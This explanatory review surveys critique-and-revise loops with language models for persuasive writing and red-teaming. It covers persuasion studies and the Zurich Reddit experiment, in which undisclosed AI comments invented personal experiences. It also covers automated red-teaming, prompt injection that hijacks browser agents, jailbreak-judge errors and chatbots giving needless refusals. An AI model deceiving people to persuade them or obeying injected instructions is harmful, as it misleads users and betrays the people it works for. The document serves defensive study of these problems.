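Self-criticism added almost nothing, while the trained critic helped both writers. For the reasoning model, however, a vote over eight answers did better than revision, although voting doesn't work for free-form text such as a letter. The methods also had unequal budgets, since the critic trained from the reasoning model wrote about 8,000 tokens per criticism.

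Training the ordinary critic to copy a larger model's criticisms raised the share of answers it judged correctly from 51.8% to 80.6%. Yet accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. Many of the criticisms located the error but gave only vague advice about fixing it. Tang and colleagues then rewarded the critic for correct verdicts, which raised accuracy after revision to 18.5%. In the last stage, they also rewarded it for the share of revisions that were correct, and accuracy reached 21.2%, compared with 19.6% when they continued with the verdict reward alone.

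A letter has no correct answer to check a revision against, so the reward has to come from a comparison. In Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization, the method that Yu and colleagues use to train critics, the writer makes M revisions from each criticism and a judge compares each one with the draft:

reward = (number of revisions preferred + ½ × number of ties) / M

Suppose the clinic's critic produces two criticisms of the same letter, and the writer makes five revisions from each. "Move the date to the top" leads to three better letters, one tie and one worse letter, for a reward of (3 + 0.5)/5 = 0.7. "Make it warmer" leads to one better letter, two ties and two worse letters, for a reward of (1 + 1)/5 = 0.4.

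Training makes criticisms with high rewards more likely. In the ideal solution, each criticism's probability is multiplied by a factor proportional to e^(reward/β), where a larger β keeps the critic closer to its starting point. With β = 0.3, the odds that the critic gives the advice about the date rather than the advice about warmth grow by a factor of e^((0.7 − 0.4)/0.3), or about 2.7. If the writer would have improved the letter anyway, both rewards rise equally and this factor stays the same. Luck is harder to remove, because a gap of 0.3 can easily arise by chance with five revisions per criticism, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that five may be too few.

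Researchers trained five small critics and tested them on dialogue, summaries, questions, mathematics and code. Before training, the critics' average rewards ranged from 63.6 to 75.8 out of 100. When the writer revised without criticism, the average was 72.6, so an untrained critic was not reliably better than none. After training, the critics' averages ranged from 78.8 to 84.3. These scores come from a judge model, but people also compared revisions of 200 texts for one of the critics. They preferred the revision based on the trained critic's advice in 49% of cases and the one based on the untrained critic's in 26.5%.

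A second human comparison is less encouraging for prose. It tested Yu and colleagues' critic against a rival that had learned to write criticisms that a judge model rated highly, regardless of what the writer did with them. People clearly preferred the revisions from Yu and colleagues' critic in mathematics and code. In dialogue, they preferred its revisions in 35% of cases and the rival's in 42.5%, which is no clear difference with only 40 texts per task.

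*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* tests critics on creative writing and research reports, which are closer to persuasive writing. The critic's reward depends on whether its criticism identifies a real weakness, whether the writer acts on it, and whether that aspect of the text improves. A critic with 8 billion parameters, trained this way for a particular writer, beat an untrained one with 120 billion. Among untrained critics, the larger ones wrote criticism that scored higher on its own but led to little extra improvement in the text on average. Judge models gave all these scores, none of which measured persuasion.

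### Which difference is worth paying for

Giving the critic different information has the best support, including the only direct evidence from adversarial text. In Bethany and colleagues' attacks on fact-checkers, the writer and critic were both GPT-4o, but the loop still did modestly better than blind attempts because it received the target's responses.

The evidence for using a fresh session comes from work on planted errors and on story selections that contain no prose. A fresh session is still a sensible default because it takes so little extra effort. Changing only the model's role has weak support in mathematics, where self-criticism barely changed Tang and colleagues' results. It may help more with prose, since *Self-Refine* reported gains on several writing tasks with one model in both roles.

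Using a different model as the critic helps when that model is more capable than the writer or has been trained to advise that particular writer. The evidence that a different model helps without such training comes from code and mathematics, and even there it doesn't show that using a different model is enough. No study here compares a same-model critic with a different-model critic on persuasive text and then measures whether human readers change their minds.

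The clinic can therefore start with the model it already has. It should open a new session and show the critic only the letter, without saying who wrote it. If the clinic has money left over, talking to a few residents who ignored the last letter would probably improve the criticism more than subscribing to a second model.

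## Whether people are persuaded or only the judge model

Most of the gains in persuasiveness so far are in a judge model's ratings of a text. A loop meant to persuade people works only if it changes readers' minds too, and few experiments have tested this. The most thorough test of a critique-and-revise loop is the September 2026 study by Kronfeld and colleagues, who ran their loop against simulated opponents and brought in human readers twice.

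### Twenty claims and eighteen hostile readers

The loop wrote short replies to twenty pro-Russian claims about the war in Ukraine that recur on X. For each claim, the team set up three writers, one to aim for persuasiveness, one for emotional engagement and one for shareability, meaning how likely a user would be to repost the reply. All 60 writers ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an old model by 2026. Each writer's starting instructions used the style that had done best on its measure in a pilot, in which five politics students compared pairs of replies drawn from a set of 390 in many styles.

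In every round, the eighteen simulated readers acted as both judge and critic, scoring one reply from 0 to 100 and criticising it. Kronfeld and colleagues chose committed supporters of the claims, reasoning that a reply good enough for them should also work on people with weaker views. That is plausible, but a hardliner may raise objections that have never occurred to a neutral reader, and a 35-word reply has little room to answer them.

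To check the imitations, the team showed each model ten unfamiliar posts and asked it to identify those written by the account it imitated. The models were right 86% of the time, which is impressive given that all the account holders had the same political views. But the test only measures whether a model recognises someone's style. Nobody asked the account holders what they thought of the replies, so the study doesn't show whether the models could also predict what would change those people's minds.

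The paper plots the scores for one group of five claims about NATO. Persuasiveness rose and fell without steady gains. Emotional engagement rose and then settled, while shareability rose sharply in the early rounds, levelled off and slipped a little. Persuasiveness was also the most volatile measure across the other claims. Kronfeld and colleagues find this natural, since real hardliners resist persuasion too. It may also mean that the criticism did not help much.

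They then compared the first three rounds for each claim with the three rounds around its best score. For four of the six groups of claims, persuasiveness barely increased, and the differences between groups could be due to chance. Even these small gains are overstated, because picking the best round favors scores that are high by chance, and averaging over three rounds reduces this effect without removing it. The loop also keeps the instructions from its best-scoring round, so its result always combines the effects of criticism and selection.

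### Two students and 840 pairs

In the first human check, Kronfeld and colleagues had the two most consistent students from the pilot compare 360 pairs of replies from the loop's runs, to see whether they would pick the replies that the simulated readers had scored higher. On persuasiveness, the students did so when the gap in scores was large, but not when it was small. On emotional engagement and shareability, agreement was weak or absent even for large gaps.

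Of the plotted scores, shareability had risen most clearly, but people did not see the shareability that the simulated readers saw. This mismatch would be expected if the revisions persuaded only the judge model. The students' comments help explain it. Many replies contained grammatical errors, nonsensical metaphors and misplaced emojis, and these faults remained after repeated rounds of criticism from eighteen simulated readers.

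The team responded by adding guidelines on grammar, coherence and natural tone to the refined instructions. It then ran a second check with 480 new pairs. Half of them set a reply from the refined instructions against one from the original instructions, and the students preferred the refined reply in most cases:

| Measure | Refined reply preferred | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness | 81.87% | 131 of 160 |
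| Emotional engagement | 80.63% | 129 of 160 |
| Shareability | 83.75% | 134 of 160 |

The other half paired two refined replies or two unrefined ones, and there the choices looked random, as they should.

The two students preferred the refined replies by large margins. But the refined instructions had both gone through the loop and received the guidelines, while the original instructions had neither advantage. The guidelines came from human feedback, and the same two students had judged the old replies, so they may well have liked replies without the faults they had complained about. A fairer test would add the same guidelines to the original instructions and measure how much of the 82% remains.

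The check also doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. The students chose between two replies, and nobody recorded their views on the war before or after. Someone who already rejects a claim can find one rebuttal far more convincing than another without changing their opinion. The students were also at a university in Japan, a different audience from the pro-Russian accounts that the loop targeted.

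### The simulated test

The last experiment used simulated readers again. The same eighteen characters, now played by Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the pro-Russian claims themselves, either alone or with a reply. A lower score means the reply weakened the claim more.

| Score of the claim | No reply | Plain reply | Refined reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness | 91.38 | 56.95 | 49.82 |
| Emotional engagement | 87.50 | 56.07 | 33.27 |
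| Shareability | 87.80 | 58.93 | 39.18 |

Refined replies beat plain ones on all three measures, and the differences are statistically significant. On persuasiveness, however, a plain reply achieved 34.43 points of the 41.56-point drop, or 83%. The refinement loop can account for at most 7.13 points, and even those have other possible causes. The plain writer had no style chosen from the pilot, no example replies and no naturalness guidelines, and it had a different length limit. The comparison therefore does not isolate the contribution of refinement, although Kronfeld and colleagues write that it does.

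The drop is suspiciously large. In a large experiment on real people, described below, a 200-word message shifted opinions by 6 or 7 points out of 100. Here, a plain reply of at most 280 characters lowered a claim's score among its most committed simulated supporters by 34 points. The two studies used different questions, and the simulated readers were told to take the reply into account, which encourages a lower score. Still, these supporters seem far too easy to persuade, like the simulated reader in the belief-tracing study that even a deliberately naive persuader could win over. The order of the three conditions may well be right, but we can learn little about people from the distances between them.

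### When people are the judges

Using human judges instead of a model solves only part of the problem, because their impressions of persuasiveness are also a proxy. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, from August 2026, compares such impressions with a formal measure of who won the debate. Its platform, PERSUASIO, hosted 192 debates on British government policy among 13 computer science students and nine model set-ups. More than 3,000 people then read pairs of excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker, making 9,702 choices.

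Under the formal measure, the platform tracks what each debater has asserted, and a debater loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. Otherwise the debate is a draw. The models took the first nine of 22 places when ranked by readers' impressions, but under the formal rules a student came first and students held five of the top ten places.

Each of the three models debated alone, as a multi-agent system, and as a multi-agent system that could look up arguments in a database. The table gives their ranks.

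| Model | Version | Rank by impression | Rank by formal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Alone | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | Multi-agent | 5 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | Multi-agent with database | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3 | Alone | 9 | 12 |
| Grok 3 | Multi-agent | 4 | 3 |
| Grok 3 | Multi-agent with database | 2 | 14 |
| Mistral Medium | Alone | 8 | 2 |
| Mistral Medium | Multi-agent | 7 | 8 |
| Mistral Medium | Multi-agent with database | 6 | 5 |

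The paper concludes that the multi-agent versions widened the gap between impression and argument, which is true for GPT-4o. For Grok 3, the plain multi-agent version did better on both measures, and only the version with the database fell behind on the formal one. Mistral Medium shows no such pattern. With 22 debaters and no significance tests, some of these differences are probably noise.

The multi-agent versions are also weak evidence about criticism, because they select sentences within a single turn and have no critic to explain what is wrong. Some agents propose sentences, another picks the most persuasive set, and another removes overlaps.

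The formal ranking also has a weakness, because each model decides whether it has conceded. A model that never concedes therefore has an advantage over one that concedes to a good point. The researchers acknowledge that a neutral referee might rank the models differently. It is safer to treat sounding convincing and holding a position as separate achievements, and neither shows whether a listener's view of immigration or welfare changed.

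Individual human readers agreed poorly about which speaker was more persuasive, at 0.188 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Yet readers on the left, in the centre and on the right produced almost the same overall ranking. A loop that relies on two readers will mostly reflect their personal taste, but a few thousand readers can give a stable answer.

### One judge, three different answers

The choice of question matters for model judges as well. *ARGUS* (Hu, 2026) tested a system that profiles its audience, plans an argument, looks up evidence, and then criticises and revises the draft. For comparison, the same writer models produced a direct draft, a planned draft, a draft revised with *Self-Refine*, and a text based on multi-agent debate, in which two agents argued opposite sides before one final pass combined their material.

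Hu tested three writer models on three sets of topics, for nine settings in total. GPT-5.4 judged all the texts by comparing them in pairs, by scoring each one's persuasiveness separately, and by playing a sceptical reader and reporting how far each text had changed that reader's mind. The table shows the number of settings in which each method did better than a direct draft.

| Method | Rating from paired comparisons | Persuasiveness score | Simulated sceptic |
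|---|---|---|---|
| *Self-Refine* | 7 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 3 of 9, with 2 ties |
| Multi-agent debate | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| ARGUS | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

The paired comparisons suggest that self-criticism makes arguments better, the persuasiveness scores suggest that it makes them worse, and it made little difference to the simulated sceptic. All three results come from the same judge reading the same kind of text. The paired comparisons may measure overall quality more than persuasion, which would explain part of the conflict. With 30 topics per set, some of the differences will also be due to chance.

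ARGUS did better than a direct draft on every measure, and its revision step seems to matter, because removing it hurt performance more than removing any other part tested. The system's own evaluator scored drafts 0.32 to 0.47 points out of 5 higher on average after revision. However, the system returns an earlier version if a revision scores lower, so these averages could hardly have fallen. ARGUS also used web searches and many more model calls than a direct draft, and Hu did not give the simpler methods comparable resources.

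Three students then ranked the five texts for each of 30 topics, and ARGUS also came first in their rankings. Their agreement was modest, at 0.242 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Their comments explain more about the effects of revision than the rankings do. They often found the *Self-Refine* texts logically clear but flat, and one description was "correct but rigid". Hu concludes that model judges give more weight to complete structure, explicit reasoning and dense evidence, while people also want a text to sound natural and tell a story. A critic that favours the same qualities as a model judge will presumably make a text more structured and dense, much as the judge in Khan and colleagues' debates rewarded length.

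Hu acknowledges that a student may rank an argument highly because it supports something the student already believes. The paper leaves the comparison of simulated and real changes of opinion to future work.

### Approval is easy to raise

The measure can be even less related to persuasion than this. Baba and Chudziak (2026) built *CAF-Gen*, a loop that turns annotated student essays into formal maps of their arguments. One copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro creates a map, and another reviews it and lists any problems. The reviewer accepted 34.6% of the maps on the first attempt and 91.3% within five rounds. Baba and Chudziak take the rise as evidence that the loop is needed.

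The rise looks less dramatic next to a reviewer that pays no attention. If a reviewer accepted 34.6% of maps at random in every round, the share accepted within five rounds would be

1 − (1 − 0.346)⁵ = 88%

The acceptance rate alone can hardly show whether the loop improves maps or just repeats until one is accepted. Baba and Chudziak also compared the first and last versions of the maps for ten essays and found the last version better every time. When they checked the accepted maps against the original annotations, they found that the maps preserved nearly all the original links between statements. About a third of the links in the accepted maps were new, some of them sensible and others redundant. This is decent evidence of improvement, but the sample was small, the researchers judged it themselves, and they assessed the structure of the arguments rather than their effect on readers.

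The persuasive dialogues of Ma and colleagues are closer to the subject. Their system has a monitor that sends back faulty lines and a model that checks whether each change of opinion follows logically and whether the speakers repeat themselves. This model returns weak lines with feedback, so it critiques the text as well as filtering it. But the human checks mostly concerned the quality of the writing. Pairs of readers tried to tell the system's lines from versions a person had rewritten, and both readers were right in 29.25% of cases, against 25% for guessing. GPT-3.5 wrote the lines and GPT-4 only checked them, so newer models should do at least as well.

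Two people also rated 50 dialogues. They gave clarity 3 out of 3 and the introduction of new information only 2.34, their lowest score. To measure persuasion, a model estimated how far each speaker's opinion had shifted, and the speakers were also models. Ma and colleagues report that these estimates align closely with human judgements, but the humans were judging the shift in an imaginary speaker and did not report any change in their own views.

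### Real changes of opinion, without a critic

The best evidence that a model's choices can affect real opinions comes from a study that used no criticism. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 UK adults to talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the difference between the groups' final ratings measured persuasion.

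Participants who only read a 200-word message moved by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and by 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did. Conversation moved participants 2.94 points more than the message did with GPT-4o, and 3.60 points more with GPT-4.5. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect, so they had not simply been polite to the chatbot.

The team trained a judge model on more than 56,000 conversations with known changes in people's opinions. In a form of best-of-N selection, the persuading model wrote at least twelve possible replies at every turn, and the judge picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. New participants then talked with the resulting system.

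| Persuading models | Effect without selection | Gain from selection |
|---|---|---|
| Two openly available Llama models | 7.3 points | 2.32 points |
| Models as their developers released them | 9.8 points | 0.63 points |

Selection clearly worked on the first group. It lifted the small Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. The developers' own models gained much less, and in one of the two experiments they gained nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves the judge less to choose from. If so, selection may help less as models improve, and a critic that can prompt new content might help more. Their study didn't test this, because it included no critique or revision.

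Chen and colleagues tested model judges on Reddit replies and found that their verdicts barely matched whether people's opinions had changed. Those judges relied on general knowledge of what is persuasive, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues' judge was trained on measured changes in opinion. The studies differ in many other ways, but the contrast suggests that giving the judge better training data may help more than running further rounds with a poor judge. The earlier calculation showed that when the judge is imperfect, only part of each gain in score carries over to people.

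The most persuasive models made the most checkable claims, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But where special training and instructions made a model more persuasive, they also systematically made its claims less accurate. A loop that rewards only persuasiveness does nothing to prevent the same loss of accuracy. Kronfeld and colleagues found that the toxicity of replies aimed at persuasiveness fell after refinement, but they did not check the replies' facts.

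These results come from paid participants who talked for nine minutes on average. The Oxford Internet Institute points out that the effect outside a study may depend on how many people are willing to have long political conversations. The models also date from early 2025. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) later reported that AI had overtaken skilled human persuaders.

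### The trial nobody has run

Criticism needs to be tested on people, as selection has been, and a basic design for testing written text already exists. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 835 American readers to texts from one of five sources and measured their opinions on ten issues before and after. A small model trained on persuasive arguments changed opinions more than its earlier version did. Further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments added almost nothing, raising the effect from 0.178 to 0.185 on the study's scale.

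That null result is weak evidence against preference training in general. The pairs came from the same data as the previous stage, and with about 175 readers per group, the study could easily have missed a small gain. The result for the neutral text, which made no case, is more useful for a future trial. Opinions shifted by 0.056 after people read it and by 0.055 after they read GPT-4's persuasive texts. Without the neutral group, GPT-4 would have seemed to persuade people a little.

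A trial of the critique-and-revise loop should therefore add a neutral text to the three already proposed (a single draft, the best of N drafts, and a text from the loop at a matched budget) and randomly assign readers to the four. Each method needs to produce many texts on many issues, or one letter that happens to be unusually persuasive could decide the result. Fact-checkers should check the claims, and a second survey a month later would show whether any difference lasts.

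The number of readers depends on how small a difference the trial should detect. If d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level requires about

n = 16 / d²

readers in each group. Suppose that opinions on a 100-point scale vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, after allowing for what readers thought at the start. A difference of 2 points then requires 1,600 readers per group, or 6,400 in all. A difference of 0.63 points, the gain that Hackenburg and colleagues found from selection with the developers' own models, requires about 16,000 per group, or some 64,500 in all. That is a lot of people, but fewer than Hackenburg and colleagues recruited. Having each reader respond to several issues would reduce the number.

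Testing texts on people who are already arguing online avoids the cost, but it can mean experimenting on them without their consent. Researchers at the University of Zurich did this on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. They posted AI-written comments without telling users, and some of the comments described invented personal experiences. When the forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, they objected that nobody had consented and that the forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments. The researchers replied that the question was important and that a realistic test required users not to know. After the protests, they decided not to publish their results.

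A survey avoids most of this dispute. Participants can agree in advance to read persuasive text, and the researchers can tell them afterwards who wrote it and which claims were wrong. The survey can also use issues on which people have opinions but a language model would do little damage by changing them, such as whether to keep a small coin in circulation, one of the ten issues that Dalmiere and colleagues used.

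## Red-teaming with critique-and-revise loops

Suppose the clinic adds a chatbot to answer questions about the blood-pressure check. The staff want it to admit when it doesn't know, so they test it on fifty fixed questions before the launch. It does well. For example, when they ask whether visitors from abroad can have the check, it says it doesn't know. A month later, a resident asks which door to use for the evening session, and the chatbot names one, even though the clinic has never held an evening session.

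A critique-and-revise loop might have caught this. Running the fifty questions again would not have, because none of them contained a false fact. The critic could have noted that the chatbot handles plain questions, and the writer could then have tried questions that assume something untrue. After the first invented answer, the writer could have asked about parking, prices and opening hours to see how widespread the problem was.

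A critique-and-revise loop can help defenders find problems that nobody thought to include in a fixed test set, because each new question is based on the chatbot's previous answers. If the clinic changes the chatbot, the loop's questions change too. Each failure also gives the developers a specific problem to fix.

In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) compared stored tests from collections of known risks with a critique-and-revise loop. In the loop, a writer creates a test, the target answers, and a judge, which is also the critic, scores the answer, explains the score and suggests a follow-up. With Kimi K2.6 as the target, they tried seven models as both writer and judge, in all 49 pairings. Failures included harmful answers, unsupported claims and needless refusals. The stored tests produced failures 0% to 5.5% of the time, depending on the judge, while the loop produced them 8.1%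 to 77.0% of the time, depending on the pairing.

Feedback explains only part of this gap. The loop deliberately returns to weak spots, so its failure rate does not estimate how often ordinary users would encounter a failure, as Zhang and colleagues stress. They also did not compare the loop with a writer that reworded the stored tests without seeing any results. In the attacks on fact-checkers described earlier, such blind rewording achieved most of the full loop's success rate, and it might have done so here too. The comparison is therefore good evidence that writing new tests helps, but weaker evidence that criticism does.

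A loop also has to divide its tests between known weak spots and areas it has hardly tried. Zhang and colleagues use a rule called Thompson sampling. If a category has had n tests and f failures, the program draws a random number from the distribution

Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1)

and tests the category with the highest draw. Suppose the chatbot has failed six of ten questions about opening hours. A category with no failures in one test will still outdraw opening hours about 19% of the time, because one test proves little. A category with no failures in twenty tests will do so about once in 10,000 draws. In one run of 99 tests, the first twelve covered every category without finding a failure. The thirteenth found one, and 58 of the 87 tests after the first twelve went to the two weakest categories.

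### From a failure to a repair

A failure that a judge model reports still needs confirming. *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) had three models vote on each suspected failure and a fourth settle any split. The deliberately weak target model eventually failed all 45 tasks. The three judges were unanimous on every reasoning task but split on a third of the instruction-following tasks. Some of those were designed to be close calls, such as a request for a detailed explanation in a summary of exactly three sentences. The clinic's case is easier, since any staff member can confirm that there is no evening session.

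The clinic could tell the chatbot that there are no evening sessions, but the chatbot would still invent other things. A broader fix uses the failures as training examples. OpenAI described such a fix to its Atlas browser in December 2025. Its automated red-teaming had found a new class of prompt injection, in which text that an AI agent reads, such as a web page, contains instructions meant to hijack it. The company retrained the agent's model and strengthened the safeguards around it. OpenAI said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved (Fortune, 2025). According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*, the company aims to find new attacks earlier and keep making them harder to exploit.

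Training on failures risks teaching the model to refuse anything that resembles them. Zhang and colleagues suggest pairing each failure with a safe answer that people or several judges have reviewed, and keeping the training examples out of the later tests, but they have not yet tried this.

The clinic then needs to repeat the old questions to check that the repair worked on the known failures, ask ordinary questions to check that the chatbot still helps people, and run the loop again to see whether the weakness survives in another form. The plain-language defence for fact-checkers was never tested with a new run of the loop.

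If the repaired chatbot answers forty fresh, randomly chosen questions without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It also helps to record the number of rounds before the first failure, because the failure rate alone can hide differences. In Khandelwal's study, the failure rate was 100%, but the instruction tasks took 2.4 rounds on average and the other tasks 1.1. A repair that raises the number from two rounds to nine is an improvement, even if the loop still causes a failure eventually.

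### A writer and a detector that improve against each other

Fake-news detectors go out of date as fake news changes. In *A Symbolic Adversarial Learning Framework for Evolving Fake News Generation and Detection*, Tian, Ho and Chen (2025) tried to keep a detector current by making it compete with a fake-news generator. Their system, SALF, improves both by rewriting the instructions each one follows.

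The writer takes a fake story from a public dataset and rewrites it without changing its meaning. The detector is a staged debate in which one team of models argues that the story is true, another argues that it is fake, and a judge model decides. The writer receives criticism drawn from the debate record. The detector receives feedback only after it misses a fake, when the team arguing that the story is fake is given the part of the writer's instructions that describes the writer's strategy. Real defenders would seldom have access to an attacker's instructions.

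After one update, the detector caught 21.7% of the fake stories based on a Chinese dataset, up from 16.5%, and 53.4% of those based on an English one, up from 44.9%. Tian and colleagues report these gains as 7.3 and 7.7 points of F1, a score that combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flagged stories that are fake. But the test contained no true stories, so every flagged story was fake. A detector that had become more likely to flag any story, true or fake, would have scored just as well.

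Tian and colleagues also tested the updated detector only on first-round fakes from the writer whose strategy it had just received, so there is no evidence that its gain held outside the loop.

The writer's gain carried over to five outside detectors, whose F1 scores for fakes fell by an average of 53.4% in Chinese and 34.2% in English. The English falls ranged from 4% for a small specialised detector to 69% for a general chat model. People also found the rewritten fakes harder to spot. However, Tian and colleagues compared the rewrites with the original stories, not with a single rewrite made without criticism, so some of the effect may come from a fluent model polishing clumsy text.

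The rewritten fakes may therefore be more useful to a defender than the updated detector. The defender could use them to test other detectors, provided the test set also includes true stories and fakes from writers not used in the loop.

### How to read an attack success rate

A red team that only wants examples of failures can ignore its attack success rate, but the rate can mislead people who use it to compare systems or methods. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rate normally counts goals achieved, however many attempts each goal took. Repeated tries therefore raise the rate even if nothing improves. In one published comparison, a method could sample 392 replies per goal and its rival only one. With 392 tries, a 1% chance of success per try becomes a 98% chance of at least one success.

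Judges also make mistakes, and these can differ between systems. Let a be the true success rate, h the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and e the share of failed attempts that it wrongly counts as successes. On average,

reported rate = h × a + e × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail half the time, with a judge that is right about 80% of the answers from each. For the first system, the judge flags 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 30% of the acceptable answers, so the reported failure rate is 60%. For the second, it flags 76% of the failures and wrongly flags 16% of the acceptable answers, so the reported rate is 46%. The second system looks considerably safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on its answers.

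Real judges can be much worse than this. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared three general-purpose models with human labels on 596 responses, and the models recognised between 6% and 65% of the successful jailbreaks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that specialised judges performed only slightly better than chance under attack conditions. In that study, people labelled 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful and, by the paper's counts, confirmed 1,437. Methods that sample many replies were especially prone to false alarms, and a loop that continues until the judge flags a success runs the same risk.

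Both papers recommend multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of its claimed successes that are real. This removes false successes but doesn't add back the ones the judge missed. For the system with a reported rate of 60%, the precision is 75%, so the corrected rate is 45%, but the true rate is 50%.

#### The instructions behind the rate

Results also depend on what people tell the attacking model to look for. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, took the instructions from five real exercises and adapted each to three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 sets. They gave every set to the same attacking model and used the same judge and the same procedure for refining attacks. For each set, the model produced 100 attacks on each of five targets, and 20,812 of the 22,500 attacks gave usable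 results.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Detail about the harm | 18.3% low, 16.1% medium, 17.3% high |

In their statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm requested shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target model. The kind of harm therefore mattered almost as much as which model was under attack.

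The figures for examples and definitions are less certain than they look in the table, because both features came with the five original sets of instructions, which differed in many other ways, and a single judge scored everything. But Feffer and colleagues' broader conclusion, that nobody can interpret a success rate without the instructions that produced it, doesn't depend on any one row. If publishing the full instructions would be risky, they recommend describing the main features.

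#### When the judge rewards a miss

A judge's mistakes do more damage inside a loop because they steer the next attempts. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) studied this at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*. They trained an attacking model against the guardrails of financial chatbots, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the main judge. The attacker learned from scores and had no critic, but a critic that relied on the same verdicts would pass on the same mistakes.

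They illustrate one mistake with an invented case in which the goal is to get a chocolate-cake recipe, but the chatbot replies with somebody's email address and phone number, and the judge records a success. The chatbot has failed badly, but the attack has not achieved its goal. Rewarding the attack teaches the attacker to do something other than what the red team wanted to test.

To find real cases, the team picked out 274 successes for which the judge's explanation suggested such a mix-up. One of the researchers reviewed them and found that none had achieved its goal. Another scoring model, Jev, rejected 223 of them, or 81%. These results don't show how common false successes are, because the team had chosen suspicious cases. They also don't show that Jev is the better judge, because a very strict scorer would reject real successes too. On a larger set of replies, Jev recognised only 66.5%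 of the successes that Opus had credited, and nobody knows how many of those were real.

Training a cheaper judge to agree with Opus does not solve the problem. The team raised one small model's agreement with Opus from 52.7% to 92.3%, but a model that imitates Opus well may also copy its mistakes. They have not yet tested whether a more accurate judge would help the attacker learn better.

A low attack success rate can also be misleading. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* warns that when a target model writes the attacks on itself, its reluctance to write them can look like resistance to them.

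### A critic that helps the reader

The critic has so far helped the writer, but it can also help the reader by pointing out a text's flaws before the reader accepts it. Khan and colleagues' judge did better after hearing two opponents than after hearing a single advocate, but their debaters had to defend assigned answers. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a critic that was free to agree.

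A strong model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right, after reading either that argument alone or also a critique from the same strong model in another role. The score averages how well the judge does on right solutions and on wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

| Strong model | Judge | Task | Change in the judge's score with a critic, in points |
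|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (could be chance) |

With simpler instructions for the judge, the gain in the top row fell to 7.3 points but remained statistically significant. In the three pairings that improved, the judge approved wrong solutions less often, by between 7.3 and 10.0 percentage points, and rejected correct ones about as often as before.

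In the two pairings that did not improve, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. These judges also became less careful when given a critique. Elasky and colleagues reviewed a sample of correct verdicts and found that gpt-oss-20B had checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. In the other cases, it mostly summarised the critique. Both problems occurred in both pairings, so the study can't show which one matters more.

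A single critique produced nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second advocate did not match the benefit of the critic, so the extra computation doesn't explain the gain. Reading one critique per text adds little work for a reader.

However, programs and puzzles have right answers that a judge can work out. Someone who receives a persuasive letter about a miracle cure can't test its claims that way, and a critic without medical sources may have little to add. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to such texts. Even if it does, the reader will still need to check the critic's objections.

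### Objections and replies

Critics of automated red-teaming worry that it covers too little. A loop that finds one weakness may keep producing versions of it, as happened when Perez and colleagues trained their question writer. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of AI agents, one category accounted for most of the tests and failures. Their loop counters this by covering every category at the start and requiring each new test to differ from earlier ones, for example in setting or language.

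These measures help, but the loop still misses problems that stored tests find. In one comparison of how safely seven models used tools, the loop found less risk than the stored tests did in four of the models. A red team should therefore keep its stored tests, which it also needs to compare versions of a system. As Feffer and colleagues point out, neither method can rule out harms that the team didn't use it to look for.

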